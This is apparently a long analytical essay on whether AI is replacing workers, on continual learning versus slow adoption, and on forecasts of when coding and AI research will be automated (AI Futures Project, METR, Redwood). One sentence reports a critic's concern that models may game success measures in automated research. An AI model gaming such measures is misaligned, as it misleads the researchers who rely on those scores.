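One reading of these statistics is that AI has replaced few workers so far. Total employment has grown, people still start most AI work, and firms that adopt AI are hiring. According to a review by SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, employment of older workers has held steady or grown in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service.

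On the other reading, substitution has begun, but in a form that is slow to show up in the totals. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 5% a year without dismissing anyone. The first people affected are those it would have hired, who don't appear in its records. The interviews, the French data and the ADP gap all fit this account.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the second involves few jobs so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in growth for those workers equals at most 1.2% of total employment, even if AI caused all of it. AI probably caused much less, given the education adjustment, the smaller gap in official data and the steady pace since 2022. It has plausibly kept some young people from getting a first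 job, but the evidence does not support the claim that it has already replaced a substantial part of the workforce.

The same totals would become more informative if revenue kept growing. On the slowing path, revenue would reach $1.2 trillion in 2030, with $600 billion of it from the United States. If all of that American revenue came from replacing workers at half their wage, it would eliminate 12 million jobs paying $100,000 each, far more than the gap among young workers could account for. Unemployment might still look normal if people found other work. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI doubles the normal rate of growth.

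## Missing abilities or slow adoption: the arguments about the cause

Employers may have replaced few workers so far because AI can't yet do whole jobs, or because firms are slow to hand over work it could do. If missing abilities are the obstacle, a research breakthrough could start a wave of automation within a year or two. If slow adoption is the obstacle, the same breakthrough might take decades to reach most offices.

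### The hiring argument

Patel argued in his December essay that the cause is missing abilities, and he called talk of slow diffusion "cope". Firms hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An AI with human abilities would be much easier to hire. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. A firm that liked one copy could start a thousand more without interviewing them. If such an AI existed, firms would take it on faster than they take on people. They haven't, so Patel concludes that it doesn't exist.

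He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AI with skilled immigrants. Some people think that new technologies must take a long time to enter the economy. Byrnes replies that experienced, enterprising immigrants enter it immediately, and argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

A fully able worker can't always start immediately, because the law can keep them out. A surgeon who trained abroad, for example, may need years of exams before she can operate, even if she is better than the hospital's own surgeons. But most knowledge workers don't need a licence, so the comparison works better for marketing or programming than for medicine.

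A bigger problem is that few people dispute what the argument proves, that current models are not the equals of human workers. Amodei told Patel in February that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI" either. Adopting an agent that does most of a job well but occasionally goes badly wrong is different from hiring a person, because the firm has to build checks around the agent first. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast blog replied that slow diffusion is a valid explanation for agents like that. The reader added that Claude became far more valuable for programming once Anthropic had put serious engineering into Claude Code. Without that tool, people would have concluded that the same models were useless for coding. Models may be underused in other occupations because nobody has built the equivalent tool yet.

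### Why jobs might need continual learning

Patel thinks the most important missing ability is continual learning. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed after the lab releases it. Users can teach it by putting instructions and examples in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. But the model loses what it learned this way when the session ends, unless somebody saved it.

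Patel has had this problem in his own business. By June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). When he wrote an essay with a model, he rewrote its first few paragraphs because they were bad. After seeing his versions, the model began to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had retained nothing about his style. His human editors kept improving. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also considers the gap serious.

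A firm could instead train a model for each chore, as the AI researcher at Patel's dinner proposed for the biologist's slides. If the training cost $20,000 and saved her 30 hours a year, worth $60 an hour, it would take 11 years to pay for itself. The laboratory would probably have changed how it prepares slides long before then.

Patel also sees evidence in the fact that the labs pay a chain of suppliers to build environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that the labs wouldn't bother if they expected models to learn on the job soon. Amodei replied that the aim is breadth. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sweep of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it for. He expects varied practice tasks to have the same effect. One of Patel's readers suggested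 settling this by checking whether models that have trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, with no further training.

### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

Amodei thinks that existing methods may get models most of the way without continual learning. He describes learning within a context window as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. An editor who heard or read 150 words a minute through six months of full-time work, around 900 hours, would take in about eight million words, or 11 million tokens. A window about ten times as long could hold all those words, though not everything she saw.

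Amodei called longer context windows an engineering problem. Patel objected that models get worse at using very long contexts, and Amodei attributed this partly to training on shorter ones.

They also disagreed about what coding agents prove. Amodei said he rarely hears customers complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. An engineer might need six months to understand a large program, but the model can read it at the start of a session. Patel answered that programmers are unusual because the code records so much of what a newcomer needs, and that video editors have nothing like it. He seems right about most offices today, but firms could write down more of what their staff know, and they now have a reason to because models can read it.

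Patel likens passing notes between AI sessions to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, fail, and leave written advice for another who has never played. No student will play well at the first attempt, however many came before. He repeated the comparison in August 2026, in an episode transcribed in StationLM's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), and still held that notes can't get AI to do whole jobs as well as people.

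Zvi Mowshowitz answered the saxophone argument when Patel first made it, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He argued that a model can consult far more notes than a student, write itself new tools, and start again from the same state as often as necessary. Patel could begin each session with paragraphs he had rewritten himself. If a coding agent keeps undoing a hard-won improvement, someone can explain the improvement in a comment beside the code. Playing the saxophone is also a physical skill, while office work depends more on things that people can put into words. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a similar case on his blog Interconnects, calling continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected better ways of giving models access to a user's information to appear in 2026.

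In his reply to the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that learning on the job was what limited most uses of AI. He thought coding agents failed mainly because they were bad at being agents or got confused. His reply now looks perceptive, because coding agents have since become very useful without continual learning. He also thought human and machine learning differed only in degree. People notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, works in much the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both.

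Mowshowitz also pointed out that training people is expensive. Many employees take years to bring in more than they cost, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency. Few firms invest anything comparable in an AI system, and doing so would often be foolish while models improve this fast. Suppose a firm could spend $300,000 adapting a model to its own procedures and save $40,000 a month. If a new model made that work obsolete after six months, the firm would have saved $240,000 and lost $60,000 overall. If no better model appeared for two years, it would save $960,000. A pause in AI progress might therefore encourage firms to get much more out of the models they have.

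### Learning from many copies

A commenter under Patel's December essay defended *AI 2027*'s account of continual learning. In that scenario, labs first update their models every month or week, and find something closer to human learning only partway through 2027. The commenter expects the real process to take longer, but argues that the many copies of a model can meanwhile learn as a group. The copies could identify which skills customers find lacking, build environments for practicing those skills, and train the next version in those environments.

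The commenter guessed that such a group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person. If a person learns a job in a year of 1,800 hours, the AI would need 1.8 million hours of experience. Ten thousand copies working around the clock could collect that in a little over a week.

This would work for whatever is common to an occupation, such as tax law. It wouldn't teach an AI the habits of one client, because ten thousand copies can't all learn by working with that client. Patel claims that jobs are full of such local knowledge, so the reply answers only part of his argument. He also expects later copies to learn less than the first thousand did. Customers may not want labs to train on their work, though Patel predicts that labs will offer discounts to those who agree and might deny their best models to those who refuse.

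If models learned from each customer, switching suppliers would be like replacing an experienced employee with an intern. Customers now move to newer models within months and seem to lose little by it, which supports Patel's view that models aren't yet accumulating much experience on the job.

### Automated research, and Patel's change of mind

The same commenter argued that AI could speed up research on learning on the job before it can learn that way itself. If human-like learning is five to 15 years away at the current pace, AI that writes nearly all the code and helps to interpret experiments might reduce that to one to three years. Research would have to go about five times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a speedup of 1.9 times. If that applied to this problem and rose no further, human-like learning would still be about three to eight years away.

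In December 2025, Patel called this idea "super implausible". He asked how an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He compared the idea to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume.

Patel has since accepted the idea. In November he wrote, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models are still better at settling well-defined questions than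 at finding profound new ones, but Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where labs mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient.

Patel hasn't changed his mind about what is holding AI back now. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that models are still worse than people at almost everything and that their missing learning abilities make them less productive. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "it can't be my video editor". However, he now expects AI research to supply those abilities much sooner than he used to.

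His new view is hard to reconcile with his forecast that AI won't have automated all knowledge work by 2030. If AI matches every kind of expert before then, and firms can adopt it more easily than they can hire people, most knowledge work should be automated soon after. The forecast could still come true if such an AI arrives only shortly before 2030, if there are too few chips to run it, or if Patel is wrong about diffusion.

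Patel was one of many people who shortened their forecasts that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that they were right to do so, but that many were catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

Some people who expect fast progress disagree. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". The critic Cindy Wu argued that the hard part of research is finding a measure of success that a model can't game. Patel suggested several in reply, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

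Games are a cheap and quick way to test learning, but they produce a score, and most jobs don't. To find out whether an AI editor understands a podcast's audience after six months, someone may have to employ it for six months. Automated research could therefore make much slower progress on this kind of learning than on mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

### The case for slow adoption

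Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods can improve quickly, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's use spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change. Where a mistake could kill someone, organisations want evidence that a system is safe, and regulators may demand more. Collecting that evidence takes time, however capable the model is. Firms also have to change who does the work, who checks it and who is responsible for it before they get most of the benefit.

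Narayanan (2026) defended this framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* at a machine-learning conference in July. He takes seriously the possibility that a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, might overturn it, but argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. American cities had power stations by the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920. Many owners first put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics,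 and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

AI companies' sales have grown far too fast to fit a simple comparison with electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose about 60-fold between the start of 2024 and October 2026. You and Bye judge that the two companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. AI is easier to adopt than electricity was, because customers already have the computers and internet connections it needs.

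Fast sales show that firms are quick to buy AI, but firms may still be slow to reorganise around it. Similarly, a factory owner who swapped his steam engine for an electric motor without reorganising his factory still bought electricity. AI sales are also small so far, and AI's share of American output is roughly a tenth of computers' share of business income.

Amodei takes a middle position, which he calls "fast, but not infinitely fast". A programmer can install Claude Code in minutes, and one at a large company has no technical reason to start later than one at a startup. But he told Patel that individual programmers and startups adopt a new product many months before a large company that sells food does. The large company's lawyers have to approve the product, its security staff have to test it, and its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then plan how 3,000 developers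 will use it. His co-founder Jack Clark also expects capability to advance quickly and spread more slowly.

Programmers at the startup and the food company can buy the same model, so its abilities can't explain why the startup adopts it earlier. Patel is therefore wrong to dismiss diffusion altogether. But a lag of several months is much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei allows at most five years between the arrival of an AI as capable as a Nobel laureate and revenue in the trillions, and he doubts it would take that long.

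### Better models or more customers

You and Bye distinguish revenue growth that comes from better models from growth that comes from wider use of existing ones. The distinction can be put as a simple product:

R = M × f

R is again the labs' revenue. M is what they would earn if everyone who could benefit from the current models were using them fully, and f is the fraction of M they have reached. Better models raise M, and diffusion raises f. Since f can't exceed 1, diffusion alone can multiply revenue by at most 1/f. You and Bye's guess that $300 billion of revenue could still grow to a trillion without better models implies that f would be at most 0.3 when revenue is $300 billion.

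If missing abilities are the main limit, revenue should jump when better models appear and level off between releases. Revenue should instead keep rising for years, even without better models, if slow adoption is the main limit.

Claude Code had been on sale for about half a year when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The product's revenue run rate rose about fivefold between September and early February, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that coding agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected. Corporate legal and security reviews probably didn't loosen enough in five months to explain that growth. The models had become good enough to trust with longer tasks, so a lack of ability had probably been holding back sales before that.

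Revenue growth after that is harder to interpret. Revenue kept climbing through the spring and summer, as it would if slower firms were catching up, but the labs also kept releasing better models, and each release may start its own adoption curve. The labs have never gone long enough without a release to show what effect diffusion alone would have.

### Firms that start from nothing

A new company has no old departments to reorganise. If habit and organisation keep people in their jobs, companies founded since coding agents became reliable should need far fewer staff than older rivals for the same output, and should take customers from those rivals. If AI lacks necessary abilities, new companies will run into the same gaps as older ones and hire people to fill them.

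The evidence on this is thin, and a few tiny, valuable firms wouldn't settle the question. WhatsApp had 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014, long before coding agents existed. A proper test would compare ordinary new firms with ordinary old ones, including those that failed.

Patel's young business is a small example. He is enthusiastic about AI and has spent weeks trying to automate parts of the business, but it still employs human editors. Anthropic is another example. Amodei says some of its engineers no longer write any code, but they still work there as engineers. He warned Patel that AI could write 90% of a company's code, or even do every task its engineers do today, while the company found new work for them. The surge has changed how programmers work, but neither example suggests that firms can do without people simply by starting fresh.

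### Places with few barriers

Legal and organisational barriers are probably lowest inside the labs, which have strong reasons to promote their own models. Lambert (2026) noted in *Where I stand on RSI* in September that only the frontier labs were running thousands of agents at once. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research teams went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Use can evidently rise very fast where barriers are low, which supports the adoption argument. But the labs also have the tasks that suit models best, because much of their work is coding.

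A better comparison is between different kinds of work that face the same adoption barriers. A freelance programmer and a podcaster like Patel can both buy any model without asking a lawyer. The programmer now hands over large parts of the job to a model, while Patel still can't hand over his video editing. Adoption barriers can't explain that difference. Code is easy to check by running it, and Redwood Research expected the largest gains on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. A model editing an interview has no similar test, and it can't look up what the audience likes the way it can read a program.

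The two comparisons suggest that slow adoption delays the use of coding agents by months, while missing abilities account for much of the gap between programming and other office work. Legal delays could be much longer in medicine and other licensed professions, and the coding surge provides little evidence about them.

Some experiments remove the organisational barriers. Wiblin describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. Both were set up to give AI the job, so no cautious executive has to approve it, but models still struggle with such messy work.

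## Forecasts of when the work itself will be automated

Forecasters of full automation mostly estimate when AI will gain the abilities it still lacks, and their estimates range from 2027 to the 2040s. The range is wide partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different events. AI could write all of a lab's code years before it can do all of the lab's research. It may take longer still before AI can do every job that people can do remotely, and firms would then have to hand those jobs over to it. Patel's forecast is about jobs that firms have handed over, while the most detailed models are about code.

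### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A leading lab with such an AI would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. The lab could still keep every engineer, because the definition only compares losing the engineers with losing the AI.

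*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated the date from the time horizon of the best models, the uplift AI gives a lab's programmers, and the leading lab's revenue.

The time-horizon method came first, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A forecaster decides how long a task an Automated Coder would have to handle, then counts how many times the best model's time horizon must double to reach that length. Suppose the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is ten hours and the requirement is a working year, or 1,800 hours. That takes about 7.5 doublings, or 30 months if each takes four months. Requiring three years instead of one adds only about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one in the spring, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

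The result depends much more on whether the doublings speed up. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait falls from 30 months to 22, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, the wait is 42 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* notes that this one assumption could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Lifland and colleagues concede that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

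They prefer to work from uplift, and assume that its excess over 1x grows exponentially. The wait is then

months = d × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

where d is the number of months the excess takes to double. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the wait doubles to 42 months and the date moves to early 2030.

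The present uplift is also uncertain. The table gives the wait for a target of 20x:

| Present uplift | Excess doubles in 3.5 months | In 5 months | In 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The top row starts from roughly what METR measured among its returning programmers, and the bottom row from what Anthropic's staff reported about themselves. The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That rise alone would imply a doubling every two months, but Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend.

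Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't distort the trend unless it has been getting worse. That is right if the surveys are comparable, but they are not very comparable. The 1.25x figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean from a later survey. He chose five months partly in deference to researchers who had the impression that growth was slower.

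A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a more basic objection, that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over more and more of the coding, so uplift indicates how much is left. The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports the reader, because a programmer who still does 5% of her job by hand, while AI does the rest instantly, has an uplift of exactly 20x. In the simple model, the Automated Coder has arrived at that point, yet she could still be indispensable for that 5%. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is plausible but is much of what sceptics dispute.

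### Revenue as a measure of ability

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading lab's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or

revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The index stood at 161 in August and was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship and then guess how much the leading lab will be earning when its AI first qualifies as an Automated Coder.

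Suppose the answer is $1 trillion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July, so it would have to grow about 15-fold. That corresponds to 18 more points on the index, or 14 months of growth at tenfold a year. But the forecasters doubted that tenfold growth would last, and assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, the run rate would reach $1 trillion in 17 to 20 months, around the beginning of 2028.

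Growth has since been much slower. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, after growing at a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion in September 2029. One slow quarter doesn't refute the method, but it shows how much the projected date depends on the growth rate.

The forecasters themselves caution that a lab can raise its revenue without improving its models, by giving customers more of its computing power or charging higher margins. Even if that share and those margins stay the same, revenue may not grow exponentially with the index. Some of their readers trust revenue less than any other input. One pointed out that competition could drive down revenue while models kept improving. Another said that adoption and financing terms could keep sales growing even if models stopped improving.

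The method is still more defensible for coding than it would be for accounting, which has contributed little to the revenue being extrapolated.

### The forecasters' dates

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because one person guessed all the parameters and the three methods feed into the same larger model, with the same assumptions about computing power and research. The group tried not to look at results while choosing numbers, but admits that it may have unintentionally leaned towards its existing views.

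Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by judgement. The resulting dates for the Automated Coder have moved a long way in a short time:

| Forecaster | Median at the start of 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
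| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The medians span just over two years, but the ranges are very different. Kokotajlo thought there was a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland put the chance at nearly half.

Lifland sets his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed. He did the same with the group's previous model. It gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone when his median was 2030, and he thinks his date looks more accurate so far. He also suspects that a shortage of training data could slow progress. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

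All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't apply if governments or the labs deliberately slow it down.

### Keeping score against *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo also uses *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025, as a forecasting tool. Lifland summarised the plot in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. In the scenario, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and within about a year it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

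Lifland explained that most team members considered 2027 close to the most likely single year, though many readers took it as the date the team expected. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, give every other year less, and still have a median in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing, but he had moved it later by publication.

The AI 2027 scenario contains many dated numbers, so its team can estimate how fast actual progress is compared with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. The August estimate was 70–90%, depending on which metrics are used and how they are averaged.

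To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the scenario. The Automated Coder appears in it at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the pace, that takes

1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years

and the date becomes mid-2027. At 90% it is March 2027, and at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, early 2028.

A single average hides large differences between the metrics. Uplift had progressed far more slowly than the rest, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the scenario's start. Uplift is more directly related to automation than most of the other metrics. As far as the team can tell, the Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026, but that has less to do with how soon AI will write all the code.

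### The November revision

Less than three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their August forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

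All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody slows development substantially. This is an AI so good that a lab would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

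Several rough methods support the new date. Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation, and extending those trends gives late 2027. Extending the staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. A third method extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027.

The group also ran its August model again and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures is February 2027. This is the weakest of the methods. Such futures were very unlikely under the model, and the group now says the model was wrong, so its rare fast runs may not be a good guide to what happens next. When the group also required a modest speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the median date moved later.

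Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. He gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3-fold to threefold. If the true figure is 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress only 1.24-fold, and most of the reason for the revision disappears.

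The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, because it makes sense to do so when researchers become more productive. If this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. AI would then have to explain only about a 1.5-fold speedup within a total acceleration of 1.9-fold.

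He also tests the very large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. An informal poll in October gave 12x, and Tadepalli had earlier used 7x to explain METR's result. But he calculates that if each researcher really worked seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the models, which by the same method implies that each works only about 1.3 times as fast. His numbers fit a rule that making everyone U times as fast is worth about as much as having U² times as many people, because a larger team doesn't get proportionally more done. A 7x speedup would then be worth about 49 times as many people, so a lab could fire 98% of its staff and still get about as much done as it would without the models.

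Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher than 1.3x, but not hugely higher. He also says Google DeepMind's recent return to the front would be surprising if better internal models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive lead. His doubts weaken the case for 2027 but don't show that the date is wrong, because Anthropic's progress did speed up, whatever the cause.

### A simpler model, and why it gives 2032

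In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa built a smaller model of the same process, with eight parameters where the AI Futures Project's had 33. Its central assumption links a, the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, to effective compute, E, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

a / (1 − a) = (E / H)^v

H is the level of effective compute at which AI has automated half the tasks, and v is how readily better AI turns into more automation. Kwa guesses that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2.

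To get from half the tasks to 99%, the left side has to rise from 1 to 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). If 1/v is 2.5, that is nearly 100,000-fold. Kwa assumes computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in about four and a half years. It takes under three years if 1/v is 1.5 and seven and a half if it is 4.2. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up research and for computing power growing more slowly after 2029. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

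METR describes the model's assumptions as deliberately conservative. AI never automates the last few tasks, extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and AI has no superhuman research taste. Even so, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

The gap between 2032 and the August dates for the Automated Coder is smaller than it looks. If people do only 1% of the tasks, their uplift is up to 100x, while the simple uplift model stops at 20x, which corresponds to 95% automation. In the example where 1/v is 2.5, AI reaches 95% about a year and a half before 99%. Kwa's milestone also covers all of AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments as well as writing code.

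Kwa's model predates most of the year's evidence. He assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and half of AI research tasks by January, for an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Kwa (2026) argued from Anthropic's code output that uplift at Anthropic was above 2x by the second quarter. That fits the faster half of his simulations better than the slower half.

Redwood Research puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, which falls between the two models' forecasts. That was almost double Redwood's previous estimate, though it called its guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

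### From AI research to all remote work

An AI that can do a lab's research might soon learn to do everything else. Lifland and colleagues expect roughly that, which is why they give such high odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR's report has no bearing on the step from AI research to other work, because it measured progress in AI research at one company. People who expect a long wait mostly argue that other jobs need data that labs can't produce themselves, so evidence that labs are getting faster shouldn't change their minds much.

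Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize, said on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that they expected AI able to replace remote workers around 2045 or later. They argued that AI had mastered tasks that are hard for people but easy for computers, such as mathematics and exam questions. Abilities that come naturally to people could be much harder to build, including working toward a goal for months, judging what matters in a messy situation and working with colleagues. They also argued that each major advance had needed an enormous increase in computing power, which can't keep growing so fast once spending on it takes up a noticeable share of the world economy.

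They also doubted that AI could reach these abilities by thinking harder inside a lab. In their view, technology advances together with the economy around it, through experiments, equipment and the experience of many users. They compared talk of an intelligence explosion to describing the Industrial Revolution as an explosion of horsepower.

Coding agents arrived much sooner than a 2045 date implied, and they can now stay on course through long software projects. That counts against the first argument, at least for work that a computer can check. The argument about data from outside the lab has held up better. Models still can't edit Patel's videos, and we can't infer from forecasts based on programming when they will be able to.

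Forecasts from inside the labs have sometimes been too early. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and the best public model still fails more than half of the projects in the freelance index.

### What wider groups of forecasters say

Larger groups tend to give later dates. In early September, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was February 2033. Metaculus defines AGI by a set of tests, so even a correct forecast wouldn't show when people will lose their jobs.

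Answers to such surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. The survey is too old to be much of a guide to AI in 2026, but the gap is a reason not to quote any one date as what experts believe.

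Economists have been more willing to call for research than to give dates. In July, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, signed an open letter that described the coming change as "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The letter asked policymakers to prioritise studying the likely effects (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Anthropic surveyed nearly 11,000 members of the public, who expect real productivity gains and some pain for workers in exposed jobs.

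Superforecasters and the public did badly in Todd's scoring, so a late median forecast from a large group isn't strong evidence against an early date. But Todd scored forecasts of things like benchmarks and revenue, and nobody yet has a track record in forecasting the automation of whole professions.

### From what AI can do to what firms have handed over

Sorting the forecasts by milestone removes some of the apparent disagreement:

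| Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A lab would sooner lose its engineers than its coding AI | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 (Lifland and colleagues, August) |
| AI alone beats the best human research team | Probably in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November) |
| AI does over 99% of AI research | Late 2032 (METR) |
| AI is able to do all remote or white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November); around 2045 or later (Erdil and Besiroglu) |
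| Firms have handed over all knowledge work | After 2030 (Patel) |

The forecasts in the first three rows differ by a few years, partly because their definitions differ. In the fourth row, forecasts of nearly the same thing are almost two decades apart.

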